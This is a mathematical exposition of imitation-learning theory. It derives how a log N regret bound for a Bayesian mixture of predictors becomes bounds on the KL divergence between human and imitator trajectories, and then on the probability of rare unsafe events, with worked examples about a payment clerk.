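# From log-loss regret to trajectory-level bounds on how far an imitator departs from a human

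## Imitators, logarithmic loss and the log N regret bound

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying a demonstrator who already performs the task. Engineers have used it for driving, robot control and game playing. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that training language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) fits the same description. Imitation learning is attractive for safety because if a careful human would almost never do some terrible thing, a system that acts as the human does should almost never do it either.

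Whether that inference holds depends on how close the copy is and how closeness is measured. Prediction theory guarantees that a system that averages over N candidate models of the human will, over all its predictions combined, predict the human almost as well as the best of the N. Safety depends on how the system acts, though, and this guarantee covers only its predictions.

### The human, the imitator and the environment

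This section uses the set-up from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), with lighter notation. At each time step t = 1, …, T, an agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The history hₜ contains all actions and observations before step t. A policy maps each history to a probability distribution over the next action. The human's policy is p(a | h) and the imitator's is q(a | h). The environment, μ(o | h, a), maps each history and action to a probability distribution over the next observation.

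Policies and the environment may depend on the whole past, so the human need not be consistent from one day to the next. The human's policy is a distribution because the same person facing the same history may act differently.

A trajectory x is the full sequence of actions and observations over T steps. When the human acts throughout, its probability is

P(x) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

Replacing p with q in the product gives Q(x), the probability of the same trajectory when the imitator acts throughout. Both products use the same μ, which assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever took it. Cohen and colleagues call such a setting fair, and doubt that imitation accomplishes anything otherwise.

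A system that holds a policy q can use it in two ways. The first is to predict the human's actions. At each step, the system assigns probabilities to the possible actions, the human then chooses one, and that choice is added to the history. A bad prediction only lowers the system's score.

The system can also act alone, drawing each action from its own predictions. A trajectory made this way is called a rollout. Each action the system draws becomes part of the history, so an odd action at step 3 leads to a history at step 4 that the human might never have produced, and on which nobody has checked the predictions.

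Practitioners commonly train imitators in the first way and deploy them in the second. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes the usual way to train command-line agents, in which the student model learns to predict a teacher's actions on histories that the teacher generated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and similar systems, warns that low imitation error on demonstrations does not guarantee success once the system's own actions affect what it sees. Much of the classical theory sets this difficulty aside. For example, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* explicitly assumes that the predictor's action does not influence the environment.

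### Log loss

The log loss of a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the action the human took. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.11 nats if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, 4.6 if it was 0.01, and 13.8 if it was one in a million. If the probability was zero, the loss is infinite.

Log loss therefore penalises confident errors heavily. One action to which the imitator gave a probability of 1 per cent adds about as much loss as forty-four actions given 90 per cent each. A count of mistakes would add at most one per step, whereas log loss has no upper limit, and *Soft-Bayes* (2019) notes that a single round of poor prediction can produce a large loss.

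What makes log loss convenient is how it adds up. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total over T steps is

L = −log [ q(a₁ | h₁) · q(a₂ | h₂) · … · q(a_T | h_T) ].

The term in brackets is the probability that the system gave to the human's whole sequence of actions, given the observations as they came. Regret is the system's total log loss minus that of the best single predictor on the same sequence. It is therefore the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the best predictor gave the sequence divided by the probability that the system gave it (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*). To show that regret is small, it is enough to show that the system's probability is not much lower than the best predictor's.

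### The mixture and its regret

Take N predictors f₁, …, f_N, each of which gives a probability fᵢ(a | h) to every action after every history. They may be N trained networks, or N hypotheses about what the human is up to. The mixture starts with weight 1/N on each and then repeats three operations:

1. It predicts with the weighted average, q(a | hₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) fᵢ(a | hₜ).
2. It observes the human's action aₜ and multiplies each weight wᵢ(t) by fᵢ(aₜ | hₜ), the probability which that predictor had given to the action.
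3. It rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

The second and third operations together are Bayes' rule.

A betting example shows why this works. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a gambler who, before each of many horse races, spreads his whole fortune over the horses in proportion to the probabilities he gives them. Suppose he instead divides his money equally among N tipsters at the start, lets them bet it, and never moves money between them. After any number of races, he has at least the money held by the best tipster, which is 1/N of what he would have had by giving that tipster everything. Each tipster's current share of the total money is that tipster's weight in the mixture.

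The proof is the same argument in symbols. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that predictor i gave to the human's first t actions, that is, the product fᵢ(a₁ | h₁) · … · fᵢ(aₜ | hₜ), with Fᵢ(0) = 1. Because the update multiplies in one factor per step, the weight of predictor i before step t is proportional to Fᵢ(t−1). The mixture's probability for the action at step t is then

q(aₜ | hₜ) = Σᵢ Fᵢ(t) / Σᵢ Fᵢ(t−1).

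Multiply these fractions together for t = 1 to T. Each numerator cancels the denominator that follows it, which leaves Σᵢ Fᵢ(T) on top and Σᵢ Fᵢ(0) = N below:

q(a₁ | h₁) · … · q(a_T | h_T) = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(T) ≥ (1/N) maxᵢ Fᵢ(T).

The inequality holds because a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses it:

L(mixture) ≤ minᵢ L(fᵢ) + log N.

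The regret term does not depend on T, so the bound is the same for ten steps and for ten million. The proof assumes nothing about the human or the environment. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi allow an unknown mechanism to generate the sequence, even one that adapts to the forecasts to make them fail. The human need not be among the N predictors, but if all of them are poor, the bound guarantees only that the mixture is not much worse than a poor predictor.

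The log N bound can't be improved for this mixture in general, because the regret is exactly log N when every predictor except one gave probability zero to what the human did. The regret is often smaller. Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, state the mixture's total loss as an equality, which for N equally weighted predictors is L(mixture) = −log [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−L(fᵢ)) ]. This equality implies that if ten predictors out of a thousand tie for best, the regret is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, instead of log 1000.

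### Three predictors over four steps

Suppose a clerk either approves a payment request or refers it to a superior. Three predictors, which for simplicity ignore the history, give approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The clerk approves the first two requests, refers the third and approves the fourth.

| Step | Clerk's action | Weight of f₁ | Weight of f₂ | Weight of f₃ | Mixture's probability for the action | Mixture's log loss |
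|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.568 |
| 2 | approve | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.118 | 0.712 | 0.340 |
| 3 | refer | 0.669 | 0.298 | 0.033 | 0.212 | 1.549 |
| 4 | approve | 0.315 | 0.560 | 0.125 | 0.645 | 0.439 |
| After step 4 | | 0.440 | 0.521 | 0.039 | | total 2.896 |

After two approvals, the first predictor holds two thirds of the weight. The clerk then refers a request, an action to which that predictor gave probability 0.1, and it loses the lead. That step accounts for 2.303 of its total loss of 2.619 nats. The second predictor, which was never very confident, has the lowest total loss at 2.449 nats, and the third finishes at 5.051.

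The mixture's regret is 2.896 − 2.449 = 0.447 nats, below the bound of log 3 = 1.099. The update rule provides a check, because it makes the regret against any one predictor equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its final weight to its starting weight, here log(0.521/0.333) = 0.447. This also shows why regret can never exceed log N, since each predictor starts with weight 1/N and no weight can exceed one.

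### Unequal weights, and where the result comes from

Equal weights are a choice. Give predictor i a starting weight wᵢ instead, with the weights summing to one, and the same cancellation shows that the mixture gives the sequence probability Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ(T). That is at least wₖ Fₖ(T) for any predictor k one cares to name. Hence

L(mixture) ≤ L(fₖ) + log(1/wₖ) for every k.

Setting wₖ = 1/N gives the earlier bound. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the derivation in three lines. The weighted form also covers a countably infinite list of predictors, which cannot all have equal weights.

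One standard choice, which Cohen and colleagues give as an example, is to let the predictors be computer programs and make each weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. The regret bound for a program of k bits is then k log 2 nats, up to a constant. This is 69 nats for a program of 100 bits and about 5.5 million for a program of one megabyte, which is a reasonable size for a model of a person. The bound is still finite and independent of T, but it is too large to be useful for any trajectory of ordinary length.

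The result comes from at least two lines of work. Zhdanov and Vovk trace the algorithm to DeSantis and colleagues (1988) and identify it as the log-loss case of the Aggregating Algorithm. Vovk (1990) developed that more general algorithm in *Aggregating Strategies*. It combines a pool of strategies so that the total loss stays close to that of the good ones, whatever the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook covers both the log N bound and the version for countable lists.

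The other line of work comes from the theory of induction. Solomonoff (1978), in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*, proved convergence theorems for a universal mixture. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that his result covers sequences drawn from any unknown computable distribution. Hutter, citing Solomonoff, states the log(1/w) bound for any finite or countable class. The bound takes a different form here. Hutter assumes that the true distribution belongs to the class and bounds a KL divergence, which is an average over the sequences that distribution generates.

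### Two measures of the distance between P and Q

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

KL is the average, over trajectories the human produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each trajectory's probability under P to its probability under Q. Equivalently, it is the expected extra log loss from predicting with Q when the data come from P. KL is never negative and is zero only when P and Q agree. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the human can produce a trajectory to which Q gives probability zero.

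The order of the arguments matters because the forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages over what the human does, while the reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over what the imitator does.

Total variation is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event, where an event is any set of trajectories, such as all those that contain a crash:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

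Total variation lies between 0 and 1. Conventions differ between papers, so their bounds may not be directly comparable. For example, Hutter's "absolute distance" omits the factor ½ and is therefore twice the total variation.

If the human approves with probability 0.9 in a single decision and the imitator with probability 0.5, the total variation is 0.4, the forward KL is 0.37 nats and the reverse KL is 0.51 nats.

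Total variation is the more directly meaningful of the two for a system that acts. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) notes that controlling the total variation between two policies' distributions over whole rollouts is equivalent to controlling the worst-case gap in their expected reward over all bounded reward functions.

### The task

With N = 1000, the regret bound is log 1000, about 6.9 nats, over the whole life of the system. Whatever the human does, the mixture assigns those actions at least a thousandth of the probability that the best of the thousand predictors assigns them. This guarantee covers only histories that the human produced. Once the human leaves, the mixture draws its actions from its own predictions, and the problem is to work out what a regret of at most 6.9 nats implies about Q, the distribution of the trajectories that follow.

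## Turning the regret bound into a divergence between whole trajectories

The log loss on a sequence and the probability of a trajectory both come from multiplying the one-step probabilities q(aₜ | hₜ), so a bound on log loss also constrains Q, at least on trajectories the human might produce.

### The environment cancels

Take any trajectory x that the human can produce and divide P(x) by Q(x). At each step, the numerator contains p(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) and the denominator contains q(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ). The environment's factor is the same in both, because x fixes the history, the action and the observation. It cancels, which leaves

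P(x) / Q(x) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ).

Nobody has to know or model μ. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses the same cancellation in training. The log probability of a demonstration under a candidate policy is the sum of the log probabilities the policy assigns to the actions, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. So choosing the policy with the lowest log loss is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation of the human's whole trajectory law. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) covers the reverse case, in which an agent knows its own actions but not its environment. The agent mixes models of the environment, and the KL divergence is conditional on the actions.

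Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [ P(x) / Q(x) ] = Σₜ log [ p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Now average both sides over the trajectories that the human produces. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q) by definition. On the right, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the term for step t depends only on the history hₜ and the action aₜ. Average it over the action first, with the history held fixed, and then over histories:

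E_P log [ p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ) ] = Σₕ P(hₜ = h) Σₐ p(a | h) log [ p(a | h) / q(a | h) ].

The inner sum is the KL divergence between two distributions over a single action. Adding up the steps gives the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E_{hₜ∼P} [ KL( p(· | hₜ) ‖ q(· | hₜ) ) ].

*Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) states the rule in one equation for sequences with no separate environment. The rule is an exact equality, and *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* points out that this exactness is important. For the squared Hellinger distance, another common measure, only inequalities connect single steps to whole sequences, and they can lose a factor as large as T.

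### From log loss to KL

The human's own policy p also counts as a predictor of the human. Its log loss is not zero unless the human is perfectly predictable. A clerk who approves with probability 0.9 costs even a perfect predictor 0.33 nats per request on average. What matters is the imitator's excess over that unavoidable loss. Writing L(q) and L(p) for the two total log losses on the same sequence,

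L(q) − L(p) = Σₜ log [ p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ) ] = log [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

Averaging over the human's trajectories gives

E_P [ L(q) − L(p) ] = KL(P‖Q).

The expected excess log loss equals the forward KL between whole trajectories. This holds for any imitator, whether a mixture or a single trained network. Since L(p) does not depend on q, lowering the imitator's expected log loss by some amount lowers KL(P‖Q) by the same amount.

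The regret bound now enters, together with the assumption of realizability: one of the N predictors, say fₖ, equals the human's policy. (Without it, the bound acquires an extra term for the best predictor's own error.) On every sequence, L(q) is at most minᵢ L(fᵢ) + log N. The minimum is no larger than L(fₖ), which equals L(p). So the excess L(q) − L(p) never exceeds log N on any sequence, and neither does its average:

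KL(P‖Q) ≤ log N for every T.

With unequal starting weights the right side becomes log(1/wₖ).

The chain rule splits KL(P‖Q) into non-negative terms, one per step. With a thousand predictors, they sum to at most 6.9 nats, so the expected number of steps at which the one-step KL exceeds 0.1 nats is at most 69, even if the human acts forever.

The true value is often well below log N. Averaging the regret against the true predictor, which is the logarithm of its final weight over its starting weight, gives

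KL(P‖Q) = log N − E_P [ log( 1 / final weight of fₖ ) ].

The divergence approaches log N only if observing the human would identify the true predictor almost with certainty. If the N predictors are nearly identical, they can't be told apart reliably, but the mixture's predictions are close to the true predictor's, so the KL divergence is close to zero.

### Two requests, worked by hand

Suppose the clerk approves each request with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. The mixture has two predictors with weight 1/2 each. The first is the true one, with approval probability 0.8, and the second gives 0.4. The mixture therefore gives the first request an approval probability of 0.6. After an approval, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the mixture's approval probability for the next request is 0.667. After a referral, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4, and that probability is 0.5.

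| Actions | P | Q | Excess log loss, log(P/Q) | Regret against the better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, approve | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| approve, refer | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.223 | 0.182 |
| refer, approve | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.223 | 0.182 |
| refer, refer | 0.04 | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.588 |
| Average under P | | | 0.165 | 0.383 |

The average of the fourth column, weighted by P, is KL(P‖Q) = 0.165 nats. By the chain rule, summing the expected KL at each step should give the same number. At the first step, the KL from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.0915. At the second, it is 0.0437 after an approval and 0.1927 after a referral. The clerk approves first with probability 0.8, so the expected KL at the second step is 0.8 × 0.0437 + 0.2 × 0.1927 = 0.0735. The sum is 0.0915 + 0.0735 = 0.165.

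Both averages lie below log 2 = 0.693. The KL is smaller than the expected regret because regret is measured against whichever predictor did better on the sequence in hindsight, which is not always the true one. When the clerk refers a request, the false predictor does better.

Adding an environment changes none of this. Suppose an auditor objects to one approval in ten. The clerk approves, the auditor objects, the clerk approves again, and the auditor stays silent. This trajectory has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 under P and 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.667 × 0.9 under Q. The auditor's factors, 0.1 and 0.9, cancel, so the ratio is still 1.6, as in the first row.

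### Every sequence, or the average

The regret bound holds for each individual sequence, whereas the KL bound holds on average over sequences drawn from a distribution P. Hutter draws the same contrast between bounds for aggregating strategies and his own bounds.

A single demonstration is not enough to determine the KL. If the clerk refers both requests, the excess is −1.609 nats. It is negative because those actions were improbable under her own policy, and the mixture gave them a higher probability. The average excess gets close to 0.165 nats only over many demonstrations.

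Averaging also throws information away. In the realizable case the excess is at most log N on every trajectory, which means that

Q(x) ≥ P(x) / N for every x.

A bound on the average log ratio, which is the KL, is much weaker than a bound on every trajectory. A KL of 6.9 nats is compatible with an imitator that essentially never does something the human does once in a thousand trajectories, since a log ratio of 6,900 with weight 0.001 contributes only 6.9. So a KL bound from another argument, such as a statistical theorem about a trained network, does not imply the trajectory-by-trajectory inequality.

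### Histories the human never reaches

The chain rule averages over the human's histories, but Q is still the law of an imitator that acts alone on histories it generates itself. For a given trajectory x, Q(x) is the product of the imitator's one-step probabilities along x. If the human can produce x, she can reach every history along it, so the imitator's predictions on histories the human can reach determine how likely it is to produce x when it acts alone. Because Q must sum to one, these predictions also determine the total probability that the imitator produces a trajectory the human never would.

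Foster and colleagues use a related fact to avoid compounding errors. They compare the human and the imitator by the probability that the two choose different actions at least once along a trajectory. This probability is the same whether the human or the imitator generates the histories, because the histories coincide until the first disagreement. The comparison is most useful when the human is deterministic, since two draws from the same random policy can disagree without any error.

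The bound barely constrains what the imitator does after it first departs from the human's behavior. For example, if a human always chooses the safe one of two actions, and the imitator is a mixture of two predictors, "always safe" and "always unsafe", with weight 1/2 each, then the imitator produces the human's only trajectory with probability 1/2, so the KL is log 2. If the imitator were changed so that after a first unsafe action it returned to safety, or did something far worse than either predictor would, the KL would still be exactly log 2, because every history that contains an unsafe action has probability zero under P and contributes nothing to the sum.

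The bound constrains the imitator almost as little on histories that the human rarely reaches. If she reaches a history with probability one in a million, a total of 6.9 nats allows a one-step KL of up to 6.9 million nats there, which is no limit in practice. The total can stay low because she seldom reaches that history, but the imitator may reach it much more often.

### Weights that go on updating

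Q(x) equals the mixture's probability of x only if the imitator computes its weights from the full history at every step of the rollout. That history includes the imitator's own actions, so the imitator must apply Bayes' rule to them as if the human had taken them.

Its trajectory law is then the unweighted average Q = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the law of trajectories when predictor i acts throughout. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* defines the mixture in this form, over whole sequences, and obtains the changing weights from it by Bayes' rule. Drawing one predictor uniformly at random at the start and following it to the end gives the same trajectory law.

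An imitator with frozen weights in effect draws a new predictor at every step. In the safe and unsafe example with updating, the first action determines all later ones. If it is safe, the weight of the "always unsafe" predictor drops to zero and the rest of the trajectory is safe. The human's trajectory therefore has probability 1/2 for every T, and the KL stays at log 2. With frozen weights, each action is independently safe with probability 1/2, so the human's trajectory has probability 2⁻ᵀ and the KL is T log 2. After 100 steps, the KL is 69 nats with frozen weights, compared with 0.69 with updating.

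Both imitators take unsafe actions half the time on average, but the updating one concentrates them in half of its trajectories, while the frozen one spreads them over nearly all.

In general, if the true predictor holds weight w when the weights freeze, the one-step probabilities satisfy q(a | h) ≥ w · p(a | h), and the bound becomes

KL(P‖Q) ≤ T log(1/w).

Earlier demonstrations can bring w close to one, but the bound is still proportional to T. With w = 0.99 and a thousand steps, it is 10 nats, which is worse than the 6.9-nat bound for an updating mixture of a thousand predictors with no demonstrations. The Bayesian learner in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* also keeps its weights fixed after training, and the part of its KL bound due to limited data grows in proportion to sequence length.

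*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes networks with memory that continue to adapt to their input history after training, even though their parameters are fixed. Such a network may come close to an updating mixture. Whether it comes close enough for the log N bound to hold depends on its outputs, not on whether training has stopped.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead multiplies a factor into its weights only for actions the human chose, not for its own. The log N argument therefore does not cover it, and they need a different and considerably longer proof.

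### An environment that treats both alike

The cancellation at the start required μ to be the same under P and Q. Cohen and colleagues formalize this by including in each history a record of who chose each action, and they call an environment fair if its observations do not depend on that record. They also require that the human's policy not depend on which earlier actions were hers. A supervisor who checks more carefully after noticing that a machine made the last decision would violate this second condition.

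Without fairness, the observation factors stay in the ratio. If the environment follows μ when the human acts and μ′ when the imitator acts, the same derivation adds a second sum to the chain rule:

Σₜ E_P [ KL( μ(· | hₜ, aₜ) ‖ μ′(· | hₜ, aₜ) ) ].

Log loss on the human's actions does not measure this sum, and the regret bound does not limit it. Suppose that 1 per cent of the payment requests a clerk receives are fraudulent, and that the share rises to 5 per cent once fraudsters learn that software handles the requests. Each request then adds 0.025 nats to the sum, even if the imitator copies the clerk perfectly. After about 280 requests, the environment has contributed 6.9 nats, as much as the regret bound allows in total for a thousand predictors.

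Generating one uninterrupted piece of text seems to be an easy case. Foster and colleagues treat the prompt as the starting state and each new token as an action that the environment appends to the text, so a token has the same effect whether the human or the imitator chose it. But in a conversation the user's replies are observations, and people may well write differently to a machine than to a person.

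The equality of μ can also fail if the human knows something the imitator does not, even when nobody treats the imitator differently. Ortega and colleagues give a minimal example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The imitator sees only which box the expert opens and what it contains. Each box holds the prize half the time, so the imitator correctly assigns each choice probability 1/2, and its excess log loss is zero. But the expert always finds the prize, whereas the imitator, choosing at random, finds the frog half the time. The expert's two possible trajectories each have probability 1/2 under P and 1/4 under Q, so the KL divergence is log 2. If someone hides the prize independently in each of T rounds, the divergence grows to T log 2, while the excess log loss on the actions remains zero.

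The environment's factor differs here because only the expert's choice carries information about the box. The derivation excludes such cases by letting p depend only on the history hₜ, which the expert and the imitator both see. Before applying the bound, a reader should therefore check whether the human could see, remember or look up anything that is missing from the recorded history.

Hidden information also makes updating the weights a liability. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator choosing among five slot-machine arms. The expert knew the best arm and chose it 60 per cent of the time, while the imitator had to work it out. An imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown, whereas one that learned only from the rewards came to favour the best arm in all three. These twenty-round runs illustrate the mechanism, but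 three are too few to show how often it occurs.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about what the human knows. This conflicts with the log N bound, which requires the imitator to update its weights on its own actions. In the safe and unsafe example, if the observations do not help to tell the predictors apart, an imitator that ignores its own actions never changes its weights, and the KL is again T log 2. Ortega and colleagues agree that conditioning on one's own actions is harmless where there is no hidden information, and they expect the effect to be small where the observations soon reveal what the expert knew. In other cases, the designer has to choose between the remedy and the bound. Recorded demonstrations alone are generally not enough for the remedy, because they lack the information that explains the expert's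 choices. Their training method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can say what she would have done at each history the imitator reaches.

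## Turning the divergence into a bound on the probability of an event

KL(P‖Q) is an average of logarithms, but to judge safety we need a probability. Let E be a set of trajectories, such as all those in which the clerk's software pays a fraudulent invoice at least once. We want to bound Q(E), the probability that the imitator, acting alone, produces a trajectory in E. Several inequalities turn a bound on KL(P‖Q) into a bound on Q(E), and for the same KL the resulting bounds can differ by a factor of ten.

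### Two outcomes instead of many trajectories

The sharpest conversion for a single event keeps only one fact about each trajectory, namely whether it lies in E. For a trajectory x in E, P(x) is P(E) times the conditional probability P(x | E), and Q(x) splits in the same way. The log ratio therefore becomes a sum:

log [ P(x) / Q(x) ] = log [ P(E) / Q(E) ] + log [ P(x | E) / Q(x | E) ].

Trajectories outside E split likewise, with 1 − P(E) and 1 − Q(E) in place of P(E) and Q(E). Averaging over the human's trajectories gives

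KL(P‖Q) = d( P(E) ‖ Q(E) ) + P(E) · K₁ + (1 − P(E)) · K₀,

where K₁ is the KL between the two laws restricted to E, K₀ is the KL between them outside E, and

d(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

is the KL between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities p and q. Since K₁ and K₀ cannot be negative,

d( P(E) ‖ Q(E) ) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

*Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) derives this as a corollary of the data-processing inequality, which states that no processing of the data can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Here the processing reduces a whole trajectory to whether or not the event occurred.

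We can check the bound on the example of the clerk with two requests, where the KL was 0.165 nats. Let E be the event that she refers both requests, with P(E) = 0.04 and Q(E) = 0.20. Someone who knew only the KL and P(E) could conclude that Q(E) is at most 0.251, because d(0.04‖0.251) = 0.165. The true value is lower because d(0.04‖0.20) is only 0.111, and the remaining 0.054 nats come from differences among the other three trajectories.

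This bound is the tightest possible given only the KL and P(E). If P and Q assign different probabilities to E but have the same conditional distributions given E and given its complement, then K₁ and K₀ are zero and the inequality becomes an equality.

The largest q that satisfies d(p‖q) ≤ KL has no closed-form formula, but d(p‖q) increases as q rises above p, so a numerical search finds it quickly. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends this numerical inversion when one wants the tightest bound. The inequality also holds for every event at once, so a safety reviewer may define E after studying the imitator and needs no correction for having considered many other events first.

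### An event the human never causes

Suppose P(E) = 0. With the usual convention that 0 log 0 = 0, the two-outcome KL reduces to d(0‖q) = −log(1 − q), so −log(1 − Q(E)) ≤ KL(P‖Q), or

Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL).

When KL is small, the right side is slightly less than KL. A KL of 0.01 gives 0.00995, so the imitator causes the event in fewer than one rollout in a hundred. When KL equals log N, the right side is 1 − 1/N, which some mixtures attain. For a thousand predictors, this is 0.999, so the bound guarantees only that at least one rollout in a thousand avoids the event.

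The probability is over the whole trajectory. If E is "at least one catastrophic action in T steps", the bound needs no further factor of T, because the KL already covers all T steps.

The assumption that P(E) = 0 needs support from outside the data. A thousand independent demonstrations without the event are consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with any P(E) up to about 0.003. At a KL of 0.01, raising P(E) from zero to 0.003 raises the limit on Q(E) from 0.00995 to 0.018. The calculation needs only an upper bound on P(E), because the limit on Q(E) rises with P(E).

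### An event the human causes once in a million

Now let P(E) = 10⁻⁶ and KL = 0.01. Solving d(10⁻⁶‖q) = 0.01 gives q = 0.00996, so the imitator could cause the event in almost one rollout in a hundred, about ten thousand times the human's rate.

An imitator can reach this limit by raising the probability of E from one in a million to 0.00996 and lowering the probability of every trajectory outside E by about 1 per cent. Nearly all of the human's trajectories lie outside E, and on each of them the imitator's excess log loss is 0.01001 nats. On the one trajectory in a million that lies in E, the excess is −9.2 nats, which lowers the average by 0.000009 nats, to 0.01.

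Forward KL thus penalizes the imitator for taking probability away from ordinary behavior, and the penalty is the same whether that probability goes to a harmless quirk or to a disaster. Reverse KL, which averages over the imitator's own trajectories, would penalize the added probability directly.

The same formula gives the KL needed for a stricter guarantee, such as ruling out that the imitator doubles a one-in-a-million rate. For small p, d(p‖2p) is about 0.31p, so this guarantee requires a KL of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less. In general, the KL must be smaller than the human's rate to give a useful bound on the ratio of the imitator's rate to the human's.

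### Pinsker's inequality

Often the event is not fixed in advance, or the aim is a bound on total variation. Pinsker's inequality is the standard tool:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2).

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof that begins with two outcomes. For q > p, differentiating d(p‖q) with respect to q and integrating back from p to q gives

d(p‖q) = ∫ (t − p) / ( t(1 − t) ) dt, with t running from p to q.

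The product t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, so the integral is at least 4 ∫ (t − p) dt = 2(q − p)². The case q < p works the same way. Since d(P(E)‖Q(E)) ≤ KL(P‖Q), it follows that 2(P(E) − Q(E))² ≤ KL(P‖Q) for every event E. Choosing the event with the largest difference gives the inequality.

Pinsker's inequality loses accuracy because its proof replaces t(1 − t) with 1/4, which is accurate near t = 1/2 but about 25 times too large at t = 0.01. The inequality therefore loses little for events with probability near one half. Canonne shows that no smaller constant would work by comparing a fair coin with a coin whose bias shrinks to zero, in which case the ratio of KL to the squared total variation tends to 2.

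For rare events, a better bound is t(1 − t) ≤ q, which gives d(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) when q > p. This is a form of what *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls the refined Pinsker inequality. With P(E) = 0, it gives Q(E) ≤ 2 · KL, which is about twice the exact limit when KL is small. Ordinary Pinsker gives Q(E) ≤ √(KL/2), which shrinks much more slowly as KL approaches 0.

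The choice of bound determines how small the KL divergence must be to guarantee a safety target. Suppose the human never causes E and the target is Q(E) ≤ 10⁻⁶. The zero-probability bound guarantees this if the KL is at most about 10⁻⁶. Pinsker's inequality guarantees it only if the KL is at most 2 × 10⁻¹², which is half a million times smaller.

At the other end, Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once KL exceeds 2, for example at log 8 ≈ 2.08, because the bound it gives is then above 1.

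Pinsker's inequality also bounds differences in expected reward. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* applies it to the KL between whole sequences and concludes that the learned policy's expected reward is at most √(KL/2) below the demonstrator's. This is correct for rewards between 0 and 1, but the paper states it for rewards between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide, so the largest gap is 2 · TV by Polyanskiy and Wu's formula for total variation, and the bound should be √(2 · KL).

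### A bound for large KL

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in 1978, remains below 1 for every finite KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

One of Canonne's proofs has two steps and uses the affinity of the two laws, B = Σₓ √(P(x)Q(x)), which is 1 when the laws are equal and 0 when no trajectory has positive probability under both.

1. For each trajectory, take the smaller and the larger of P(x) and Q(x). The smaller values sum to 1 − TV over all trajectories and the larger ones to 1 + TV. The product of the two values is P(x)Q(x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (1 − TV)(1 + TV) ≥ B².
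2. Write B as the average of √(Q/P) over the human's trajectories, that is, the average of exp(½ log(Q/P)). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so B ≥ e^(−KL/2).

Together they give 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to the inequality.

Canonne shows that this bound is at most √2 times Pinsker's, a ratio it approaches as KL tends to zero. The two bounds are equal when KL/2 = 1 − e^(−KL), at about 1.59 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses a rounded threshold of 1.6 to choose between them. Both are valid at every KL, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

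More than one formula is called the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on training language models with delayed human feedback, attributes to Bretagnolle and Huber the bound TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL). Canonne traces this version to a textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov and shows that it is weaker than the square-root form. It is nearly as good when KL is large, but it never falls below one half, even when P and Q are identical. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor ½ to e^(−1/e), about 0.692. The result is slightly better than the square-root form at large KL and much worse at small KL.

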